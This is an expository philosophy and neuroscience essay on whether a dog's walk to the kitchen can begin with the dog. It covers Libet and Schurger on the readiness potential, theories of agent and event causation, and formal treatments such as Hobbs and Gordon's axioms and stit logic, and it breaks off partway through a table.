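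Benjamin Libet made the readiness potential famous in the 1980s. He asked people to watch a pointer go round a clock face and to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the pointer had been when they first became aware of intending to move. *Decoding time from space* explains that the readiness potential tended to begin about 300 milliseconds or more before that reported moment. Libet concluded that the brain starts an action before the person is aware of intending it. If he was right, a neuroscientist could find the event in the brain that begins an action.

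Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered an explanation in which there is no such event at the start of the build-up. In their model, a level of activity rises and falls in the brain, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. At each small step in time, the level changes as follows:

change in level = push − (leak × level) + noise

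The push is constant and comes from the instruction to move at some point. The leak removes a fixed share of the current level, and the noise adds a random amount, positive or negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the push adds 0.1 at each step and the leak removes half of the level. Without noise, the level would climb to 0.2 and stay there, because the leak would remove as much as the push added. If the threshold is 0.3, the person moves only when random changes happen to raise the level to 0.3.

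The readiness potential then results from how researchers average their recordings. They line the recordings up by the moment of movement, which in the model means choosing stretches of activity that all end at the threshold. Activity that ends high was usually fairly high just beforehand, so the average rises smoothly. Similar rises also happen without a movement following, but the average doesn't include them.

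Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people and chose the model's settings to match how long they waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential. The researchers then added unpredictable clicks and told people to press the button as fast as they could whenever they heard one. If the level of activity is always fluctuating, it will sometimes be close to the threshold when a click comes, and people should then respond quickly. The fastest third of responses did follow a voltage change like the readiness potential. This change began well before the click, so it could not have been preparation for a click that people had no way to predict.

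On this reading, the brain commits to moving only when the level crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Participants reported feeling the urge to move an average of 152 milliseconds before the press. Libet's gap between the brain's decision and the person's awareness of it largely disappears, because the start of the readiness potential was not a decision. Schurger and colleagues noted that they had shown only that the readiness potential *could* arise in this way.

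Bogler and colleagues point out that nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations directly. A rival model fits much of the same evidence. In that model, a starting level and a rate of climb are set at random at the beginning of each trial, and the level then rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. The model produces similar waiting times and a similar readiness potential, and predicts faster responses to clicks when the level is high. But in this model the time of the movement is fixed at the start of the trial, many seconds before the person moves.

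They also object to summaries of Schurger's model that make noise the main cause of the movement. In simulations with the published settings, the push had contributed 0.7 on average by the time the level reached the threshold of about 0.3, with the leak removing the excess. The noise contributed nothing on average, and in many trials it delayed the movement. The noise explains why a person moves at one moment instead of another, but the push is the main reason the level reaches the threshold. If a dog's brain works at all like this, hunger could supply the push while random activity determines exactly when the dog gets up.

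The dispute was still open in 2025. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded first, and the students had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to move. In the 20 students whose recordings showed a readiness potential, the build-up before the tone was the same whether they answered yes or no. It was larger when the tone came too late for them to stop. Earlier studies had linked the build-up to awareness of preparing, perhaps because they included those late trials.

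Gavenas and colleagues then simulated several explanations. If a hidden decision starts the build-up, or if activity climbs in a straight line, the "yes" trials should have shown a larger build-up than the "no" trials. A model like Schurger's matched the results best, assuming that people answer according to whether the activity rises or falls just after the tone. But if people base their answers on some other brain signal, any of the models would fit. One candidate is a rhythm over the motor area, which was weaker before the tone when students said they had been preparing. Schurger is one of the paper's three authors, so an independent test of his model would be welcome.

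*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which brain recordings became more alike from one trial to the next as people approached a movement they had chosen to make. This suggests a consistent process of preparation, which pure noise would not obviously produce.

*The performance of mind*, which appeared after the 2025 experiment, questions what Libet had timed. His volunteers had consciously agreed to move a finger before any readiness potential began. The paper argues that the decision to move had come much earlier, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. This objection holds whichever model of the build-up is correct.

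It is also unclear how far the results apply to actions with a purpose. *Action fluency and conscious intention* lists several features that can make an action voluntary, such as lacking an immediate outside trigger or having a goal, and notes that most experiments examine only one. Libet's volunteers had no reason to move at one second rather than the next. By contrast, *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (2026) treats voluntary choices, such as which mug to drink from, as gathering evidence guided by goals and preferences. A dog walking over to check for a biscuit seems more like the person choosing a mug than like Libet's volunteers.

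### Why now, and why the kitchen

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the triggering cause of a behaviour, which explains why a movement happens now, from its structuring cause, which explains why the trigger leads to this movement rather than another. He later gave the example of a terrorist who wires a bomb to a general's car. When the general turns the key, the bomb explodes and kills him. Turning the key is the triggering cause, and the terrorist's wiring is the structuring cause, because it is why turning the key set off the bomb.

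When the dog gets up after a rustle, the rustle is the triggering cause. The structuring causes include the biscuits that followed earlier rustles, because they changed the dog's brain so that it now goes to the kitchen when it hears the sound. A dog that had only heard bags rustle before a trip to the vet might respond to the same sound by hiding under the table.

If nothing rustles, the triggering cause may be a fluctuation in the dog's brain too small for anyone to notice, but the structuring causes are still there. The same distinction applies to Libet's experiment. Events in the last second before the movement help to explain why a volunteer moved just then. Her agreement to take part, made long before any readiness potential, explains why she was ready to flex her wrist at all.

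Dretske made the distinction to show how beliefs and desires can explain what an animal does even though nerve cells move its muscles. Suppose some activity in the dog's brain regularly occurs when there is food in the kitchen. If that activity came to control the dog's legs *because* it indicated food, then what it indicates helps to explain the walk. A list of the cells that fired today would not include this fact, because it is about how the cells became connected.

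The list would also leave out what Heider called equifinality, the dog's ability to reach the same end by different routes, which "the dog did it" conveys. A physiologist's record of every nerve impulse between the rustle and the kitchen door would accurately describe only that walk. If a laundry basket had blocked the hall, the dog would have gone through the dining room. Its owner, who knows only that it wanted to see what was in the bag, would expect it to reach the kitchen either way, and to go to the garage if the bag had rustled there.

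A full mechanistic explanation can recover much of this. With a good enough model of how the dog's parts are organised, the physiologist could add the basket and work out what would happen. But she would have to run the model again for each new obstacle and compare the results to find that the dog kept ending up at the same door. Whether the dog would count as a cause, in addition to the events inside it, is a further question.

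## Whether an action with causes can still begin with the agent

A physiologist can explain a dog's walk to the kitchen by the sound of a rustling bag, activity in the dog's nerve cells and its past experience of being given biscuits, without treating the whole dog as a cause. Philosophers who accept that explanation still disagree about whether the dog also caused the walk, and whether the walk can have begun with the dog. Their disagreement often concerns sufficient prior causes, which are earlier events that, given the laws of nature, leave no other outcome possible.

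### Agents as unmoved movers

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, thought that only agents cause anything in the strict sense. According to *Thomas Reid*, a survey of his philosophy, he believed that matter is inert and that inanimate things cause events only in a "lax" sense of the word. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, a chapter of a book he published in 1788, Reid defined a moral agent's liberty as a power over the decisions of his own will. A man who buys a horse acts freely if he had the power to decide whether to buy it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* adds that Reid's agents need understanding as well as power over their will, so he probably would not have counted a dog that follows a smell to food as an agent.

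Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, turned this view into an explicit argument about a man who shoots somebody:

1. If the man is responsible for the shot, he could have fired and he could have held back.
2. If events outside his control caused him to fire, he could not have held back.
3. If nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it.
4. So if he is responsible, something that is not an event caused part of the act, and that can only be the man himself.

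The events outside a man's control might be a hypnotist's commands, or his own beliefs and desires if he was not responsible for having them. Chisholm thought that a weak-willed man overcome by desire would have no alternative to acting on it, just as a weak dam has to break when a flood overwhelms it.

G. E. Moore and others had resisted this conclusion by taking "he could have held back" to mean that he would have held back if he had chosen to. That can be true even if earlier events caused the shot. Chisholm replied that the man may have been unable to choose anything else. In that case he could not have held back, even though he would have if he had chosen to. This is a good reply to Moore, but Chisholm's argument doesn't apply to the dog, because it starts from moral responsibility and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for going to the kitchen.

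Chisholm borrowed Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. He accepted that muscles move the hand and that events in the brain set off the muscles, but he thought that the man himself, and not another event, causes at least one of those brain events. In Chisholm's view, each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved". The man can cause the brain event without knowing about it, just as he can push air out of the way without knowing it when he picks up the staff.

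Explaining what the man adds is harder. If no change in him produced the brain event, then a brain event that he causes looks exactly like one that just happens. Chisholm answered that event causation has the same problem, because philosophers also struggle to say how one event's causing another differs from merely coming before it. His answer is only partly convincing. An experimenter can test whether a rustle makes dogs get up by rustling a bag on some evenings and not on others, but she can't switch the dog's own causing on and off while keeping every event in the dog the same.

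C. D. Broad, a philosopher at Cambridge, had raised a more specific difficulty in the 1930s. Suppose the dog lies on the rug from four o'clock and gets up at six. If something that happened just before six caused it to get up, that event explains the timing. But if the whole cause was the dog itself, rather than some change in it, then the cause had been there since four, and nothing about it explains why the dog got up at six and not at five. Broad concluded that an enduring thing cannot be the complete cause of an event that happens at a particular time.

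Someone who believes in agent causation could refuse to explain the timing. A radium atom can stay the same for centuries and then decay, and on the usual understanding of quantum physics nothing explains why it decays when it does. But the decay happens out of the blue, and Chisholm had said that nobody is responsible for events that happen that way.

A better reply is to let events do part of the causing. Timothy O'Connor, in *Agent causation*, defends the idea that people are fundamental causes, but prefers to call them "not wholly moved movers". In the dog's case, the rustle and the dog's hunger help explain why it got up at six without making that inevitable, and the dog itself does the rest of the causing. Broad could still ask why the dog did this at that moment and not two seconds later, but the unexplained gap is much smaller than two hours. Chisholm eventually went further, and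 by 1995 he thought he had been wrong to treat causation by agents as a separate kind and called it a subspecies of event causation.

### A cow crossing a field

Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, defends a view that applies directly to dogs. She begins with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a child who ties strings to a spider's legs and works them like a puppet's. The legs might move exactly as they do when the spider walks by itself, but the spider makes the movements only when it walks by itself. We can see this without deciding whether spiders have beliefs or intentions. Steward adds that people often scratch an itch or fiddle with their jewellery without intending to, and that these are still things they do.

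Steward thinks that an agent has the power to settle some of what its body does. A cow wandering across a field isn't free to give up grazing, but it could have wandered slightly differently, or at a slightly different time, even if everything beforehand had been the same. She calls this a two-way power in *Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), and says that plants and inanimate things lack it.

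Steward argues that there could be no agents if determinism were true, because an agent has to settle something and nobody can settle what earlier events have already settled. Clarke explains in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that Steward applies this to dancing, making a decision and absent-mindedly scratching one's head, and holds that an action must stay open in this way from start to finish. She is confident that some animals are agents, so she concludes that determinism is false.

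The claim about settling is open to doubt. A referee who follows the rules exactly still settles whether a goal counts, even if anyone who saw the replay could have predicted her decision. Similarly, a determinist can say that the dog settled whether it would walk, because the walk depended on its own brain and wants, not on somebody dragging it. Steward would answer that earlier events had left the dog nothing to settle. They disagree partly about what people mean by an action. The survey answers about whether a cat could still turn the other way give Steward only weak support.

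Chance is a harder problem. Suppose we could rewind the evening a hundred times to the moment just before the dog got up, with every nerve cell in the same state. If Steward is right, the dog might get up in 70 of the replays and stay put in 30. The dog is the same beforehand in every replay, so its getting up this time seems to be luck. Steward could say that the dog itself makes the difference by acting, but she accepts that we still need an explanation of how a result can come about neither by necessity nor by chance. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, attempts this for deliberate decisions with a model in which more than one action is physically possible and the agent has enough control over which it takes for the choice not to be luck.

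Watching the dog would not tell us whether Steward is right, because a process that follows strict rules can still produce behaviour as hard to predict as the fruit flies' turns. Steward is reluctant to count a paramecium, a single-celled creature, as an agent because conditions such as the water's temperature and acidity may fix where it goes. By the same reasoning, she would have to exclude the dog if conditions fixed where it goes, even if the list of conditions were much longer.

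### Causes in the agent's mind

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, thought that actions need no special kind of cause. In 1963 he argued that an action is an event, usually a movement of the body, and that the agent's beliefs and desires cause it. For example, a man turns on a light because he wants to see and believes that the switch will help. If the light also alerts a burglar, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event under two descriptions, so the man did both, though he did not alert the burglar intentionally.

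Davidson's main argument concerns the word "because". Suppose a woman has two reasons to leave a party early. She wants to catch the last train, and she wants to avoid her former husband, who has just arrived. Perhaps she left only because of the train. A list of her reasons doesn't tell us which one she acted on. Davidson concluded that she acted on the one that caused her to leave.

If he is right, an action can begin with an agent and still have a long causal history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view holds that an agent initiates an action when the agent's own mental states (intentions, in later versions) cause it. It doesn't matter what caused those states. The woman initiated her departure because her wish to catch the train caused her to leave, even if she had that wish because she often missed trains as a child.

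One of Davidson's own examples shows that being caused by a belief and a desire isn't enough to make a movement intentional. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would rid him of it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His belief and desire cause the movement, but he doesn't let go on purpose. Defenders of the theory therefore say that the belief and desire must cause the movement in the right way, but they have had great trouble saying what the right way is.

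In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) points out that some intentional behaviour isn't an event. A woman who doesn't want to be disturbed lets the telephone ring intentionally, but letting it ring isn't a movement she makes. A dog that stays on the rug because its owner told it to is a similar case. Hornsby's deeper objection is that Davidson's theory leaves out the agent, and she thinks adding more mental states to the list of causes would not fix this.

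David Velleman had made a similar complaint in 1992, though he wanted to repair the theory. He imagined meeting an old friend to sort out a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks irritate him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had sharpened his replies. His own desires and intentions caused what he said, yet it seems to him that his resentment was speaking, not him. Velleman described the general problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

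He didn't want to treat the agent as an extra cause, so he looked for a mental state that does what we expect an agent to do, including weighing motives against one another and adding its own force to some of them. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. People can stand back from their resentment and ask whether to act on it. But if they try to stand back from the desire to follow reasons, they do so by asking whether they have a reason to act on it, so the desire is still motivating them.

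Alfred Mele objects that a desire can't be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thinks that the man who quarrelled did take part in what he said, though badly. Mele seems right about this, at least for our purposes. Velleman was trying to explain the most fully human kind of action. A dog's walk doesn't merely happen to it, even though hardly anyone supposes that the dog asks whether its hunger is a good reason to act.

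Wallace argues in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental* that proposals like Velleman's are incomplete. Even if some system in a person's mind starts her actions, philosophers still have to explain why this means that *she* starts them. Wallace thinks they can do this without treating agents as a fundamental part of the universe, by explaining how an agent's existence depends on more basic things.

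The agent may also never have disappeared. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, reduces the complaint to two premises: that agents cause the results of their actions, and that an agent and a mental state cannot both be the cause. Some philosophers start from the agent and conclude that mental states are not causes, while others start from events and conclude that agents are not. Himmelreich notes that Alvin Goldman avoided the choice by holding that an agent and his wants can both cause an act.

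Goldman's answer is quite plausible. A car and its engine can both pull a caravan up a hill, because the engine is part of how the car does it. The dog's hunger could similarly be part of how the dog gets itself to the kitchen. But nobody thinks that the car started the journey, so Goldman's answer explains how the dog can be a cause but not yet how the action can start with it.

### Whether a neural cause rules out a purpose

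Norman Malcolm, another American philosopher, saw a similar conflict between nerve cells and purposes. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), he imagined that scientists had a complete theory of the nervous system, and asked what would become of the ordinary explanation of why a man climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the theory is true, the state of the man's nervous system was sufficient for his body to go up the ladder.
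2. In that case, he would have gone up whether or not he wanted his hat.
3. If he would have gone up anyway, wanting his hat does not explain why he did.

So if the theory were true, people's purposes would never explain what they do. Malcolm found this paradoxical, because a scientist who asserts the theory presumably does so on purpose.

The argument fails if "sufficient" does not imply "whether or not he wanted his hat". If the state of his nervous system was sufficient, he would have gone up whenever that state occurred. But the state might not have occurred if he had not wanted his hat. Similarly, when a row of dominoes falls, the fall of the ninth is sufficient for the fall of the tenth. Yet if the first had not fallen, the ninth would have stayed up, and so would the tenth.

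The man's wanting his hat may not be an earlier event in the chain of causes, because it lasts as long as he is climbing. Davidson held that each mental event is also a physical event. If the man's wanting his hat is an event in his brain, nobody could take away the wanting and leave his nervous system unchanged. Malcolm's conclusion would follow only if the wanting were separate from the events in the man's brain and had no effect on them.

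Malcolm did not think that identifying wants with brain states would help. He argued that wanting a hat means, in part, tending to do what one believes will get it, whereas the link between a nerve cell and a muscle could have been otherwise. He thought that a connection of meaning could not depend on such a fact. But a connection of meaning can be compatible with a causal explanation. "Poison" means, in part, something that harms people who take it, and toxicologists still had to find out how arsenic does the harm. Similarly, we may know from the word "hungry" alone that a hungry dog tends to go after food, and still have to discover which cells in this dog's brain make it go.

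Hornsby's work suggests another reason the explanations need not compete. On her view, someone who asks why the man went up the ladder usually wants to learn something about him that makes sense of his going, not why a particular event took place. Someone could use a record of nerve impulses to explain every movement of his legs and still not know that he was after his hat.

### Starting from simpler animals

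Most of these arguments are about people. Philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model, and Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that this makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary kinds of agency. Davidson, for example, thought that a creature needs language to have beliefs, so on his theory the dog does not act at all.

Steward describes a dog that has chased a cat up a tree. It is hard to say whether the dog believes that there is a cat up the tree if it can't tell cats from squirrels, or trees from bushes. She suggests that agency may require less than belief. A dog that sees a bag, wants what is in it and tries to get it may already be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a compromise, in which Davidson's theory describes intentional agency and simpler creatures have agency of a more basic kind.

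Starting from simple creatures carries the opposite risk, that the definition will let in too much. Potter and Mitchell start from organisms in general and try to show that a whole organism can be a cause without anything that conflicts with physics. They consider three ways in which something else might take its place:

- Events in the environment might determine everything the organism does.
- Some part of the organism, such as a particular circuit or belief, might be the real cause.
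- The smallest physical components might do all the causing, leaving nothing for larger things to do.

Potter and Mitchell answer the threat from the environment by arguing, as the dog's physiology suggested, that outside signals act on a body that is already active. They answer the threat from the parts with the example of bacteria. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims towards food, and biologists know the pathway that leads from receptors on its surface to the flagella that move it. But the same food can lead to different behaviour depending on the cell's metabolic state, and the bacterium also responds to temperature, acidity and changes in food concentration as it swims. They conclude that the whole cell is involved, so we can't pick out one part as the cause.

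This is a good reason not to attribute the action to one simple pathway, but a weaker reason to give up mechanistic explanation, because such explanations include how the parts are organised. A biologist can add the metabolism to her model, which will then describe a larger mechanism.

Potter and Mitchell answer the threat from the smallest components by pointing out that many different arrangements can have the same effect. Suppose a nerve cell has ten inputs and fires if at least three are active together. Of the 1,024 possible input patterns, 968 make the cell fire. If it fires when inputs two, five and nine are active, it would also have fired with input seven active in place of input nine. Firing depends on whether at least three inputs are active, and much less on which three. Potter and Mitchell argue that in such cases the cause is the larger pattern, not the details that happen to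 make it up.

Potter and Mitchell also say, citing quantum physics, that the smallest components must not fully determine what happens next. But the cell in the example always follows its rule, and the larger pattern still matters. They could reply that in a deterministic world the smallest components would have determined the outcome long before any pattern appeared. That would worry Steward, but it doesn't show that the pattern makes no difference, because the cell would not have fired if fewer than three inputs had been active.

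Potter and Mitchell agree with Dretske that what a pattern in the brain indicates can help explain behaviour, because evolution and learning have shaped how the brain responds to the pattern. They add that whether a response has succeeded depends on how it affects the whole dog's survival and reproduction, since nerve cells have no interests of their own.

Potter and Mitchell also use this against Davidson's view. They argue that an intention does nothing by itself and that what matters is the agent's having it. But a follower of Davidson can agree, because Davidson would call an agent's having an intention a mental state or event. If that is all agent causation amounts to, Potter and Mitchell have made Davidson's theory more biological without really replacing it.

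### A dog, a bacterium and a storm

Potter and Mitchell turn their answers into eight criteria, which they treat as individually necessary and as matters of degree. They don't discuss storms, but a hurricane is a useful test because it keeps itself going. Its winds draw water vapour from a warm sea, the vapour condenses and releases heat, and the heat drives the winds.

| Criterion | Dog | Bacterium | Hurricane |
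|---|---|---|---|
| Stands apart from its surroundings and does work to stay so | Yes | Yes | Partly; it has no skin or membrane |
| Persists | For years | Until it divides | For days or weeks |
| Has activity of its own | Yes | Yes | Partly; other winds largely steer it |
| Has parts that depend on one another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has components whose behaviour is not fully determined | Yes, if quantum physics is indeterministic | The same | The same |
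| Responds to patterns that many arrangements can produce | Yes | Yes, in a simple way | Doubtful |
| Owes its organisation to a history of selection or learning | Both | Mainly selection | No |
| Can do well or badly as a whole | Yes | Yes | No |

The dog passes easily. The bacterium also passes, to a lower degree, as Potter and Mitchell intend. Food is good for a bacterium in the sense that its ancestors survived by swimming towards it. Steward might well exclude the bacterium, since all the conditions inside and outside it could turn out to determine its path.

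The hurricane does surprisingly well until the last two rows. It didn't inherit its structure from earlier hurricanes that outlasted others, and nothing is good or bad for it. These criteria exclude the hurricane, but they also make history matter a great deal. If an exact copy of the dog had come together by chance a minute ago, it would get up when the bag rustled, for the same physiological reasons as the original, but it would have no ancestors and would never have eaten a biscuit. Potter and Mitchell's criteria seem to exclude the copy, at least at first. Anyone who would call it an agent because of what it can do now will think the criteria require too much.

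Meeting the criteria doesn't make everything that happens in an organism its action. Potter later rejected the claim that developing organisms literally control their own development on purpose. An embryo growing a leg is alive and highly organised, but in his view it isn't growing the leg on purpose.

### Which views need a gap in the causes

Finding a cause in the brain refutes only views on which the brain event should have had no such cause. The views differ in what, if anything, must lack a sufficient prior cause:

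| View | What must lack a sufficient prior cause |
|---|---|
| Chisholm in 1964 | At least one event in the brain in each act for which a person is responsible |
| O'Connor | What the agent contributes, though earlier events can influence it |
| Steward | Every action of every animal that is an agent |
| Davidson and Velleman | Nothing |
| Malcolm | Any movement that a purpose explains must lack a sufficient cause in the nervous system |
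| Potter and Mitchell | What the smallest components of the organism do next |

Treating agents as causes does not by itself require a gap in the chain of causes. *On Action and Integration* (2025) discusses John Hyman's view that an action is the causing of a change by a substance, such as a person or an animal. For Hyman, an action is human when it results from the combined working of a person's cognitive and motor systems. His definition allows the causing to have sufficient causes of its own.

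Physiologists have not settled whether the gaps Steward needs exist. The early brain activity that helped to predict how long rats would wait for water is far from a sufficient cause, but the unexplained variation does not prove there is a gap, since it may come from cells that nobody recorded. Steward's claim that the dog started its walk therefore depends on facts about the dog's brain that nobody yet knows. On Hyman's view, we can already say that the dog caused the walk. A follower of Davidson who accepts wanting and seeing in place of beliefs can also say that the dog started the walk, meaning that its own wants set it moving.

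## Formal theories in which agents start causal chains

Philosophers disagree about whether a dog's walk can begin with the dog, partly because they mean different things by "begin". A formal theory has to define the word with rules that anyone can check. Three such theories allow something to start a causal chain. Hobbs and Gordon wrote axioms for everyday talk about causes. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and John Horty developed a logic of choices among possible futures. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out what follows when somebody changes one part of a system from outside.

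### Everything an effect needs

Hobbs and Gordon use "eventuality" for both events and states, such as the dog getting up and the floor being solid. A causal complex for an effect is a set of eventualities. If all of them happen or hold, so does the effect, and if any one is removed, the rest are no longer a causal complex for that effect. For the dog's walk, the set includes a solid floor, a working heart, sound nerves and whatever got the dog moving that evening.

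The second property helps when there is a backup cause. *Causality* gives an example from the film *Gosford Park*. A woman knows that her son is going to kill his father, so she poisons the man first, and the son then stabs the corpse. The father would have died even without the poison, so the poisoning would not count as a cause if a cause had to be necessary for its effect. Hobbs and Gordon say the poisoning was in the causal complex for the death and the stabbing was not. Without the poison, the other members of that complex would not have killed him. Similarly, if the owner was about to call the dog when the bag rustled, the rustle can belong to the causal complex for the walk even though the dog would have got up anyway.

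In *Toward a Useful Concept of Causality for Lexical Semantics*, Hobbs proposes a thought experiment for deciding what might belong in a causal complex. Two possible worlds differ only in one eventuality and its consequences. If the effect occurs in one world but not in the other, the eventuality is relevant to the effect. In a row of standing dominoes, knocking over the first brings down the last, so the first domino's fall is relevant to the last one's. Once they have all fallen, standing the first one up again doesn't raise the last, so relevance can run in one direction only. Hobbs requires every member of a causal complex to be relevant to the effect, but does not treat relevance as enough for membership.

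Nobody could list the whole causal complex for a real dog's walk, so Hobbs and Gordon add a looser notion, "cause0", which is a member of the causal complex that people do not take for granted. In the example of the light, the flip of the switch is a cause0 and the background conditions are not. Hobbs and Gordon admit that this definition fails for "Gravity is the cause of my desk staying on the floor", because people normally take gravity for granted. They suggest that anyone who says this is treating gravity as something that needs attention, but leave the details for a theory of how people think.

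A cause0 is only part of what the effect needs, so the effect follows only by default, that is, unless something unusual prevents it. *Time*, another draft chapter of the book, gives two rules. If a whole causal complex is in place at some moment, the effect occurs then or later. If a cause occurs, the effect occurs then or later provided that the background conditions hold. An effect can be simultaneous with its cause but can't come before it.

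The rule that a cause of a cause is also a cause of the final effect also holds only by default. It fails when the first step removes a background condition that the second needs. For example, taking the engine out of a car makes the car lighter, and making a car lighter makes it go faster, but taking the engine out does not make it go faster.

### From willing to walking

A cause0 has to be an eventuality, and a dog is not an eventuality. Hobbs and Gordon connect agents to causes through willing, using these rules:

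- An agent causes an event exactly when the agent's willing of that event is a cause0 of it.
- By default, an agent can cause some event or other.
- If an agent's willing of an event really happens, it is a direct cause of that event, meaning that no other cause comes between them.
- Anything that is neither an eventuality nor an agent causes nothing.

In symbols, with *a* for the agent, *e* for the event and *w* for the willing, the first rule is:

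cause(*a*, *e*) if and only if there is a *w* such that will(*w*, *a*, *e*) and cause0(*w*, *e*)

With two assumptions about the dog, we can now derive the everyday statement:

1. The dog is an agent. (Assumption)
2. The dog willed its walking, and this willing really happened. (Assumption)
3. The willing was therefore a direct cause of the walking, by the third rule.
4. A direct cause is a cause, and for eventualities "cause" means the same as "cause0", so the willing was a cause0 of the walking.
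5. The dog therefore caused the walking, by the first rule.

By default, the walking then takes place, though it might not if somebody had tied up the dog. If it takes place, the dog has done it, because Hobbs and Gordon define doing an action as being the agent of an action that really happens.

Agents can start causal chains in this theory, but the dog causes the walking only in the sense that an event, its willing, causes the walking. Agent-causation theorists such as Chisholm (1964) would say that this leaves out the dog's own contribution. Davidson could accept the form of the rule, though he would have replaced the willing with a belief and a desire.

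The derivation also depends heavily on its two assumptions. In *Persons*, another draft chapter, Hobbs and Gordon make it an axiom that every person is an agent, and add that a person's willing directly causes certain parts of the body to move. She can lift an arm this way, but to move her hair she has to shake her head or use her hands. The chapter has no such axioms for dogs, so anyone deriving that the dog caused the walking has to assume that the dog is an agent and that it can will its legs to move.

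The axioms also don't define "agent" or "will". We can use the second rule to infer what to expect of something once we know it is an agent. *Causality* explains willing only by saying that an agent wills to carry out something, which then happens with no intermediate causes. Hobbs and Gordon leave the rest of the explanation to a later chapter on how plans become actions.

In *Axiomatizing Complex Concepts from Fundamentals* (2014), Hobbs and Gordon explained that everyday concepts rarely have conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so they do not see the lack of definitions as a failure. They try instead to write enough axioms to narrow down what each word can mean. This is a sensible way to help a computer draw everyday conclusions about agents, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular thing is an agent.

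### The beginning and the middle of the chain

We can test what the axioms imply about prior causes by adding a fact and checking for a contradiction. Suppose first that the rustle was a cause0 of the dog's willing. This contradicts no axiom, and by default the rustle then caused the walking too. So "the dog caused the walking" and "the rustle caused the walking" are both true.

Hobbs and Gordon's axioms also allow the willing to have no cause, because they don't require every event to have a causal complex. Hobbs and Gordon left this open deliberately, writing of the willing, "There may or may not be a prior cause."

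In other work, Hobbs and Gordon do give actions prior causes, mostly inside the agent. *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2010) includes a rule that if an agent wants a result and believes that something would bring it about, then by default this wanting causes the agent to want that something as well. A dog that wants a biscuit and believes that going to the kitchen leads to biscuits will therefore want to go to the kitchen. The paper's definition of trying also requires that having the smaller goal cause the action. So if a dog walks to the kitchen to try to get a biscuit, its walk has at least one prior cause, even in a theory of common sense.

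The rule about wanting holds only by default because there may be several ways to reach a goal, and then "the mystery of the agent's free choice intervenes". Hobbs and Gordon don't explain how the agent chooses, but they don't claim the choice has no cause.

Physiology conflicts with the axioms at a different point. The third rule allows no cause between the willing and the walking. But signals in the spinal cord and contractions in the muscles come between the dog's steps and any event in its brain that we take to be the willing. A physiologist who adds those events to the theory as causes contradicts the rule. The theory is therefore less accurate about the middle of the causal chain than about its beginning, which it leaves open.

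Hobbs and Gordon expected this objection. They write that it is irrelevant whether direct causation is possible in reality, since people certainly have the idea of it. They also let the level of detail vary. Someone who says that a man tried to lift his arm and failed is treating the lifting as a series of steps, and willing it is only the first. We could save the third rule by applying it only when people are not thinking about the steps in between.

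The third rule also prevents a willing from ever being a background condition. Suppose a dog tries to get out of the garden every day, and escapes one afternoon when somebody leaves the gate open. The axioms count the dog's willing as a cause of the escape, even though most people would say that the dog escaped because of the open gate and would take its wish to get out for granted. Hart and Honoré gave a similar status only to acts that were also free and informed, whereas Hobbs and Gordon require only that the agent willed the event.

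The corresponding passage of the 2014 paper makes a milder claim than the draft and does not include the remark that the everyday view is scientifically inaccurate. In it, Hobbs and Gordon describe a person who decides to stand up and cross the room. They say that neural events are causing this, but "we normally don't carry our analysis of the event to this ...", and we view the decision as the initial cause. The paper also says that agents can initiate a causal chain only "in the commonsense view of things". The finished book appeared three years later with about fourteen hundred axioms, and its wording and numbering may differ from the drafts.

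### Seeing to it that something happens

Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced a logic of action in the late 1980s that uses neither willing nor causes. Its basic statements have the form "an agent sees to it that something is the case", which logicians shorten to "stit". In this logic, the dog's part in the walk depends on which futures were possible and which of them the dog ruled out.

The model is a tree of moments. Each moment has one past but may have many possible futures, and a path from the earliest moments to the latest is a *history*. For each agent and each moment, the model divides the histories passing through that moment into groups, one for each choice open to the agent. By choosing, the agent rules out all the groups but one. The agent can't choose among the histories in that group, because other agents or chance determine which one comes about.

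An agent sees to it that a statement is true, at a given moment in a given history, if the statement is true in every history that the agent's choice leaves open. In symbols, with *m* for the moment, *h* for the history and *A* for the statement:

"*a* sees to it that *A*" is true at *m* in *h* if and only if *A* is true at *m* in every history in the same group as *h*

A stricter version, which Horty and Belnap called deliberative, also requires *A* to be false in at least one other history through *m*. Without this condition, any agent would count as seeing to it that two and two make four, because that is true in every history.

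Suppose the dog is lying on the rug at six o'clock and can get up or stay where it is. At the same moment, its owner decides whether it will get a biscuit this evening, which she will take to it wherever it is. That gives four histories:

| History | Dog's choice | Owner's choice | Dog is on its feet | Dog gets a biscuit | Floor is solid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get up | Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
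| 2 | Get up | No biscuit | Yes | No | Yes |
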